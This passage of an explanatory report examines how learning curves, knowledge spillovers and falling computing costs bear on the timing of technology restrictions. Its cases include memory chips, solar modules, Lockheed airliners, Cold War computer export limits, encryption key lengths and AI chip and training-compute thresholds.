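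Even if a firm learns only a third as much from a unit made elsewhere as from one of its own, it can get most of its experience from others, because the rest of the world usually makes far more than any single firm. A firm with a tenth of world output gets 10 units of experience from its own production for every 30 from everyone else's. Suppose this firm now makes the instrument for $500,000, its costs fall only through experience, and a restriction cuts off all further spillovers. If the firm keeps what it already knows and its own output grows as before, it reaches the threshold about four years later than it would have without the restriction. A firm with only 1% of world output would be 11 years late, because it depended more on others.

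Memory-chip makers could learn from one another in several ways that a ban on publishing would not have stopped. Irwin and Klenow describe Japanese firms licensing American technology in the 1960s and 1970s, engineers moving between companies in Silicon Valley, and a Japanese state-owned telephone company passing chip designs to domestic manufacturers.

Goldberg and colleagues found similar spillovers in a later period, using wafer prices that chip buyers reported between 2004 and 2019. Chipmakers in countries that began making a given generation of chip late, such as China, started at much lower prices than the pioneers had, and their prices then fell more slowly. The researchers infer that the latecomers had already absorbed part of the pioneers' experience. They estimate that costs fall by about 22% per doubling after accounting for this, but the learning effect looks much smaller if they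 don't. They can't rule out that governments subsidised the low starting prices, though the same pattern appears in several countries.

They also stress that these spillovers depend on choices. Customers place orders in several countries and carry knowledge between factories, equipment makers sell improved machines to everyone, and firms license technology or form partnerships, but all of them can refuse to do so. An estimate of λ from a period of open trade may therefore be too high for a country under restriction, because a restriction can remove the cooperation that produced the spillovers.

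Solar power gives a sense of how quickly knowledge spreads. National installation costs move toward the world average over roughly five to seven years, though the gap does not fully close in that time. In the model that Baumgärtner and Farmer use for solar, a country's deviation from the average shrinks by about 15% a year, so half of it is gone after a little over four years and about a third remains after seven. If restricted knowledge spread at this pace, a country would gain a few years from its lead.

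Learning that spreads between countries is only one explanation for the convergence. Installers everywhere buy much of the same equipment, and if a country's costs are overstated one year, they will seem to fall the next. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that learning about permits, installation and marketing stays mostly local.

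Large gaps in equipment prices can also last a long time. Chinese wind turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones, and Baumgärtner and Farmer put Chinese solar modules at about a sixth of the price in protected markets such as Japan. At the usual rate of decline in module prices, a sixfold gap equals almost 15 years of progress. Some of the gap must reflect the lack of competition behind a trade barrier, but a buyer who cannot import pays the higher price regardless.

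Helveston and colleagues fitted learning curves to solar module prices in China, Germany and the United States, allowing for the price of silicon. They then estimated what prices would have been if, over ten years from 2006 (2007 for China), each country had gradually come to learn only from panels installed within its own borders.

| Country | Actual module price in 2020, per kilowatt | Price with national learning | Difference | Equivalent delay |
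|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $250 | $387 | 54% | 3.6 years |
| Germany | $357 | $652 | 83% | 5 years |
| United States | $424 | $877 | 107% | 6 years |

The delays in the last column assume that module costs fall at their long-run rate of 0.121 a year. China loses least, as the spillover formula predicts for a country with a large domestic market.

No country did this, so the prices are model estimates. In the model, the fall in module prices comes from installed capacity and silicon prices, with no separate trend over time. If half of the fall would have happened anyway, the true penalty is smaller. But Helveston and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the cost of future isolation, because even these three countries would have to pay to rebuild a whole supply chain at home.

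### Learning from a permitted version

Governments often ban the advanced version of a product and allow the ordinary one. Whether that slows progress on the advanced version depends on how much manufacturers learn from making the ordinary one, and the evidence differs by product. Goldberg and colleagues found that a chip factory learns substantially from making other generations of chip. For memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found such an effect in only two of seven generations, and it was barely significant in those two.

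Airliners fall in between. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, which came in a standard version and, from 1978, one with a shorter fuselage. Lockheed built both in the same plants, but only about 70% of the experience from one carried over to the other. Benkard treats this as an upper limit on the carryover between two entirely different airliners.

If the permitted product has a λ of 0.7 for the forbidden product and sells in much larger numbers, banning the forbidden product will hardly slow the growth of relevant experience, so a forecaster should count sales of both.

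### Losing experience

Cumulative production can never fall, but experience can be lost as people leave and routines lapse. Benkard could test this well at Lockheed, where output swung between 4 and 42 airliners a year. Labour per airplane fell to about a sixth of its initial level by the 112th airplane, in the fifth year of production, then rose to another peak in 1980. Output was high then, so the extra hours did not come from idle workers kept on the payroll.

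Benkard explained the rise by letting experience fade. Each month, the firm keeps a fraction δ of its experience, E, and adds the previous month's output, q:

E(this month) = δ·E(last month) + q(last month)

The estimate of δ was about 0.96, meaning that Lockheed retained about 96% of its experience from one month to the next. Without new production, it would lose about 39% in a year. Labour per airplane fell by 35% to 40% with each doubling of the remaining experience. By these estimates, a one-year halt would raise the labour needed for the next airplane by about 40%, and a two-year halt would roughly double it.

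Forgetting also changes the effect of a cap on output. If a firm makes q units every month, its experience stops growing when the monthly loss, (1 − δ)·E, equals q. With a δ of 0.96, that happens when experience equals 25 months of output. After that, experience brings no further savings, whereas under ordinary Wright's law costs would keep falling slowly.

Most industries probably forget more slowly than Lockheed did. Its workers built airliners largely by hand and repeated some tasks only rarely, and under union seniority rules, one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Benkard notes that learning in semiconductors and chemicals consists mainly of fine-tuning the process. Much of what is learned that way probably survives in machine settings and written instructions. Ford's armoured cars kept getting cheaper to build after output had dropped, which is also evidence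 against rapid forgetting as a general rule.

A forecaster should therefore allow for loss of experience when the skill lies mostly with workers and the restriction disperses them. Relying on that loss is risky, because the estimate covers only one firm's loss, and an engineer who leaves a closed plant may take the knowledge to the sort of employer the government is worried about.

### When a blocked buyer starts producing

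An export ban gives its targets a reason to make the product themselves. Their first units will be expensive, but a newcomer's cumulative output doubles quickly at first. A country that has made 10 instruments needs to make only 630 more to complete six doublings, which would cut its costs by about 79% with a w of 0.38. An established industry that has made 100,000 would need to make another 6.3 million for the same percentage fall.

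The history of chips suggests that building a domestic industry is harder than the arithmetic implies. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They use this to explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of other Asian economies, which were American allies and had better access to that technology. A ban on finished products alone would have left the technology available, so a government that wants to slow a blocked buyer's own production must also restrict equipment, licences and expertise.

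But the countries that succeeded with foreign technology had little reason to try without it, so we can't tell from their history how long a determined country would take alone. Chip factories are also unusually demanding, and a simpler product would need less outside help.

Keeping one design expensive may also help a rival design. Helveston and colleagues discuss the argument that cheap silicon panels crowded out thin-film solar cells, which might otherwise have become even cheaper. They consider this debatable for solar, but cite an earlier study which found that moving optoelectronics production to East Asia made the existing technology so cheap that firms largely abandoned promising new ones. A restriction could have the opposite effect by drawing investment to an alternative it does not cover.

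A restriction can therefore speed up the relevant production. If cumulative production grows 50% faster than before, the instrument would reach the cost threshold in 13 years, assuming experience alone lowers costs, or in 15 years, assuming experience and the passage of time contribute equally. Without the restriction, it would take 19 years.

### Production that nobody can forecast

One objection to using Wright's law here is that it replaces a hard forecast of cost with a hard forecast of production. It did well in hindcasts, but those tests supplied the true later production. Production under a restriction is harder to predict than in an ordinary market because it depends on enforcement, on what other governments do and on how the targets respond.

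A forecaster doesn't need a single production forecast, because scenarios can bound the date. With an equal split, the instrument's crossing is 15 years away if the restriction backfires as above, 19 if it has no effect and 38 if it stops all production. The late bound depends on the split. The exogenous share ranges from a third to 60% in the wartime records, and a complete stop would put the crossing 57 years away at the low end of that range and 32 at the high end. The early bound, which matters more to a cautious planner, changes much less.

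An error in forecast production also causes a proportionally smaller error in forecast cost. Helveston and colleagues projected solar module prices for 2030 under two deployment scenarios. The faster scenario ends with 48% more solar capacity worldwide, but its projected US price is only 16% lower, at $221 per kilowatt instead of $262. National learning raised projected prices in both scenarios, by about 20% in the slower one and 25% to 30% in the faster one.

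Scenarios set useful bounds only if they cover a wide enough range. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from the large models used in climate research. Several of the solar scenarios had less capacity in 2040 than the world already operates. The number of scenarios did not help, because many shared the same outdated starting point. For a restriction, two extreme cases are more useful than many moderate ones: one in which the restriction fails and provokes a rush, and one in which production stops.

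The table sets out which model suits each kind of restriction. "Mixed" means the formula with both an exogenous trend and experience.

| Restriction | Model | Reason | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban, with large civilian sales elsewhere | Moore's law for the world price, plus a premium for the blocked buyer | World production hardly changes | Yearly prices, the blocked buyers' share of sales, smugglers' prices |
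| Export ban, after the blocked buyer starts producing | Wright's law for that buyer, with λ for spillovers | Its own experience is small and can double quickly | Its output and costs, its access to foreign equipment and staff |
| Worldwide limit on production | Mixed | The limit slows experience, but other progress continues | World output including secret production, costs from years of uneven growth |
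| Ban on a product with few makers | Mixed, with and without loss of experience | A few units or a few people can change the forecast | Units made by each producer, where staff and equipment go, sales of related products |
| Limit on publishing methods | Mixed, with separate experience for insiders and outsiders | Production continues while spillovers shrink | How long outsiders took to catch up before, licences, movement of staff |
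| Ban on sales before any commercial production | Moore's law, fitted to laboratory costs | There is no cumulative production to fit | Costs of successive prototypes, research budgets |

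## Cost forecasts in controls on computers, encryption and AI

Experts and officials have made several forecasts of when controlled computing capabilities would become widely available. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Export limits on fast computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries. In January 1985 the American government lifted its restrictions on the first personal computers, because manufacturers around the world were making them by the million and nobody could control where they went. It kept restricting faster machines, which can help design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines.

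From 1991 the limit used composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The older measure counted only floating-point operations, the arithmetic of scientific calculation. MTOPS also counts other operations and adjusts for the length of the numbers a processor handles. It is a calculated peak, so a real program may run much more slowly.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces the early limits. The later ones appear in reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. For 1996 onward, the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000.

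| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government also raised the limit in February 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. The rising performance limit reflects the falling cost of computing power.

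### The forecast of 1995

Goodman and colleagues wrote their study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, which wanted to know where to set the limit. They looked for the most powerful machine whose spread the government could not prevent, since a limit below that level would be pointless. They judged each machine by its size, its age, the number sold, the use of dealers, the price of the basic version and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a machine with two processors for $128,000 and the same machine with 18 processors for $1.2 million. A buyer could legally import the small version and add processors later.

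They assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when a second-hand market had formed. They therefore put the limit of control at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, which implies growth of about a third a year. They acknowledged that some models might escape control after only one year, so that each level would arrive a year sooner.

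In 1998 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced that the predictions had proved correct. But it cited the prediction that machines of over 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, a much easier threshold to meet than 7,500 MTOPS.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a computer with eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon processors had a performance of 8,983 MTOPS in October 1999, and Intel expected 12,251 by July 2000. The forecast of 16,000 was nearly twice the October figure. That comparison is a little unfair, because Goodman and colleagues also had larger machines in mind, with up to 64 processors. However, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked by a network, had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by May 1999. If clusters count, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than four. Goodman and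 colleagues had deliberately given clusters little weight, though they warned that the technology was developing quickly.

It is harder to judge whether the machines were uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that they were and no estimate of what tracking them would cost. GAO also found that China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. This only partly answers the study, which was mainly concerned with American machines being diverted through dealers and resale. Seventeen American computers did reach a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, but government agencies had no evidence that anyone had secretly upgraded an exported machine beyond the limit. A forecast that something will become "uncontrollable" needs to define the word by something an auditor can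 check later, such as the price an unauthorised buyer would have to pay.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it hard to identify any extremely important use of computers that a hostile country would probably pursue and that controls could seriously delay. In December 2000, GAO called the control system ineffective because buyers could link machines that needed no licence.

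### Time, sales volume or linked machines

Time alone doesn't explain the loss of control. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Ordinary desktops had therefore taken about eight years to reach the 1996 limit of 7,000, and were still far below the limit of 28,000 set in August 2000. Clusters, however, had reached more than double that later limit before the government set it.

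A 1999 Xeon processor was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, so about 55 of them had a combined peak of 70,000 MTOPS, ignoring losses from linking them. Intel expected a single Xeon's rating to reach 1,750 within nine months, a growth rate of about 50% a year. At that pace, one processor would have taken almost ten years to become 55 times faster. A buyer with enough money could get the same increase in peak performance immediately by buying 55 processors.

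Moore's law and Wright's law both describe the price of a processor, and neither accounts for linking processors together. Once people can link them, a limit on each machine does not limit their combined computing power. The cost of a capability is then roughly the price of one processor multiplied by the number needed, plus the cost of making them work together.

In tests that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, clusters of linked computers did best on work that divides into independent pieces, such as rendering images, and poorly on weather prediction, where the machines must constantly exchange data. Clusters often ran well with up to 8 to 12 machines, but few gained much from more. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a vendor's software,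 staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

A U.S. Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer, but the State Department argued the following year that clusters had made effective control impossible. Both could be right about different tasks. For any restricted capability, it therefore matters whether many weak machines can do the work of a strong one.

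Officials lost track of the machines because so many were sold. Computer companies told Goodman and colleagues that tracking became difficult somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand. From November 1997 to August 1999, the United States approved 4,092 high-performance computers for export to sensitive countries, nearly half of them to China. Large sales of personal computers and workstations also paid for the development of the processors used in faster machines. But these records don't include cumulative production, so they can't show whether Wright's law would have forecast the fall in cost better than Moore's law.

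Restrictions also encouraged some buyers to build their own computers. India's weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers then linked commercially available processors, and by 1992 they had a machine with a peak of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second. The components came from the same Western industry whose advanced computers the controls were meant to withhold, so Indian engineers benefited from its progress after a delay.

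### A forecast that came from the industry

When President George W. Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, his administration predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found in May 2002 that only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful machines.

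The forecast had come from industry representatives, who wanted the limit raised so that they could sell more computers abroad. They told officials that the market would soon be "flooded". The Commerce Department had a formal procedure for checking whether foreign companies sold a product, but did not use it because the industry had already made its case informally. Officials could reasonably have argued that clusters had made the old limit useless, but their forecast depended on a particular product reaching the market, which falling costs make possible but do not guarantee.

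An automatic adjustment would have avoided some of the lobbying. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year. The government instead left the 1996 limit unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it five times in two and a half years.

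If the 7,000 limit of January 1996 had grown by 40% to 50% a year, roughly the rate at which individual processors improved, it would have reached between 53,000 and 80,000 by January 2002. That would have kept controls on fast single machines while exempting ordinary ones, but it would not have solved the problem of clusters.

### How the cost of breaking encryption sets a key length

Encryption shows the effect of falling costs more directly. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the possible keys one by one. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so the cost of trying all of them is

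cost = 2^n × cost of one trial

Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the cost of trying every possible key. If the cost of a trial halves every 18 months, a key loses the equivalent of one bit of protection in that time.

In the early 1990s the United States let companies export mass-market encryption freely only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits. American intelligence agencies could break such keys, but as computing got cheaper, criminals and foreign companies could break them too. The government was restricting encryption, while the capability becoming cheap was codebreaking.

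Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a small business with $10,000 could try every 40-bit key in 12 minutes. They also gave estimates for 56-bit keys, the length used in the American government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). The table compares the 56-bit estimates with two machines built later.

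| Machine | Budget | Time to try every 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for late 1995, custom chips | $300,000 | 3 hours |
| Estimate for late 1995, reprogrammable chips | $300,000 | 19 days |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998, custom chips | Under $250,000 | 9 days |
| Estimate for late 1995, reprogrammable chips | $10,000 | 18 months |
| COPACOBANA, 2006, reprogrammable chips | Under $10,000 | About 18 days |

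The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built its machine to prove that DES was unsafe. In July 1998 the machine found a key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Blaze and colleagues were therefore right that an organisation with a modest budget could break DES. But per dollar, the machine was about 60 times slower than they had estimated for custom chips, even though it came more than two years after the estimate.

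This is probably partly because they priced chips as if a manufacturer were making them in quantity, while the foundation had to design a chip and build a single machine. If costs halve every 18 months, a 60-fold error shifts the forecast date by almost nine years. An estimate can therefore be right that some attackers can afford a capability but badly wrong about when those with less money will be able to.

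COPACOBANA, described in *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA* (Kumar, Paar and colleagues, 2006), allows a fairer test of the speed of progress because its budget and type of chip match one of the earlier estimates. In a little under 11 years, the time to try every key had fallen about 30-fold, or by half every 2.2 years. Blaze and colleagues had assumed it would halve every 18 months. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate protection and at least 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years. The 90-bit figure included about 14 bits to allow for cheaper computing, but nine would have been enough at the slower rate.

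### A key length for each year

Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this reasoning into a timetable. They started from the judgement that a 56-bit key gave adequate commercial protection in 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The key length needed in year y is

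n = 56 + (y − 1982)·(1/1.5 + 1/10)

The formula gives 70 bits for 2000 and 86 for 2020, rounded up. It applies Moore's law with a threshold cost that rises as attackers get richer and can afford a more expensive search.

By this method, a 64-bit key was adequate until about 1992. In 2002 the volunteer project distributed.net broke one after searching for nearly five years on hundreds of thousands of ordinary computers. Each key can be tried independently, so the search is ideal for linked machines.

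For RSA, a widely used system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, Lenstra and Verheul added a further allowance for better factoring methods. They judged 1,024-bit RSA keys adequate until 2002. By 2020, the largest RSA key that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits. The dates for both systems were earlier than the public attacks, as a cautious planner would want. Public attacks show only what groups that publish their results can do, not how far ahead an intelligence agency might have been.

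A user of encryption can be this cautious because longer keys require little extra computation. The formula estimates that a 128-bit key will be adequate until about 2075, and an error of several years hardly matters. A government trying to restrict computers cannot add a safety margin so easily, because every reduction in the limit also stops legitimate sales. The United States removed most of its limits on exporting strong encryption in 2000.

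### Limits on AI chips

American controls on AI chips resemble the old limits on computers. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. The chip maker Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 chip that had slower connections and so fell outside the rule.

In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed and set a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just over the limit. A lower limit applies to chips with high performance for their area. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold small chips for buyers to combine.

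The limit does not adjust automatically, so officials have to write a new rule to change it. In January 2026 the department kept the licence requirement but agreed to consider sales to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips rated below 21,000 with memory bandwidth below a set level. Chips at more than four times the 2023 limit could now qualify for a licence.

Better algorithms weaken a chip limit even if the chips stay the same. Suppose a developer has 10,000 permitted chips and the computation needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year. After one year, the developer can train a model that would previously have needed 60,000 chips running for the same length of time.

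### Limits on training computation

Other rules apply to AI models instead of chips. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

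President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses the same threshold to define which developers it covers.

The limits differ in how easily they can be changed. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from January 2027, but cannot change the law.

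The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed limit needs changing. The Moore's law formula for a crossing date can be used to calculate when the computation needed for a capability will fall below the limit, by replacing cost with computation and the threshold with the limit. The table uses the threefold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from the price of using models and the sixfold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated for training.

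| Computation first needed, compared with the limit | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times the limit | 25 months | 15 months |
| 100 times the limit | 50 months | 31 months |

A capability that needed 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10^23 in October 2026 at the slower rate, or 2 × 10^23 at the faster one. The limit would have had to fall by a factor of 11 or 49 to keep covering that capability. These calculations assume that the rates stayed constant. The slower, threefold rate comes from the use of models, so it may not apply to training.

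Meanwhile, developers have been increasing the computation they use for their largest models, so more new models exceed a fixed limit each year. The limit then covers more and more developers, but misses models that use less computation to match the capabilities of those it originally covered. Regulators need to raise the limit if they want to examine only the most advanced models, and lower it if they want to keep track of a particular dangerous capability. Eventually so many people can reach that capability that a computation limit is no longer practical. Export officials in the 1990s only ever raised their limit, because they based it on which machines they could still control rather than on the uses that worried them.

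### The role of civilian demand

All these cases concern computing, where civilian customers paid for most of the progress. In the mid-1990s the personal computer market was worth $75 billion a year, the workstation market $30 billion, and the market for larger parallel machines $2.5 billion. Goodman and colleagues thought only the personal computer and workstation markets were big enough to repay the billions of dollars needed to develop and manufacture a new processor. Military users then got those processors at civilian prices.

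Similar controls had worked much better when the machines were rare. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of communist countries secretly obtaining and using Western high-performance computers during the Cold War. These computers were large, few were sold, and buyers often needed the maker's staff to install and maintain them. The comparison suggests that the growth of a mass market did much to undermine the later limits, though the end of the Cold War also changed the buyers and the politics.

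A specialised laboratory instrument may never have a mass market, so its cost could fall much more slowly than that of a processor. A buyer can split a key search among fifty cheap computers, but may not be able to replace one precise instrument with fifty imprecise ones. The computing cases therefore give little guidance on the crossing date for such an instrument, unless its cost depends mainly on chips or its task can be divided in the same way.
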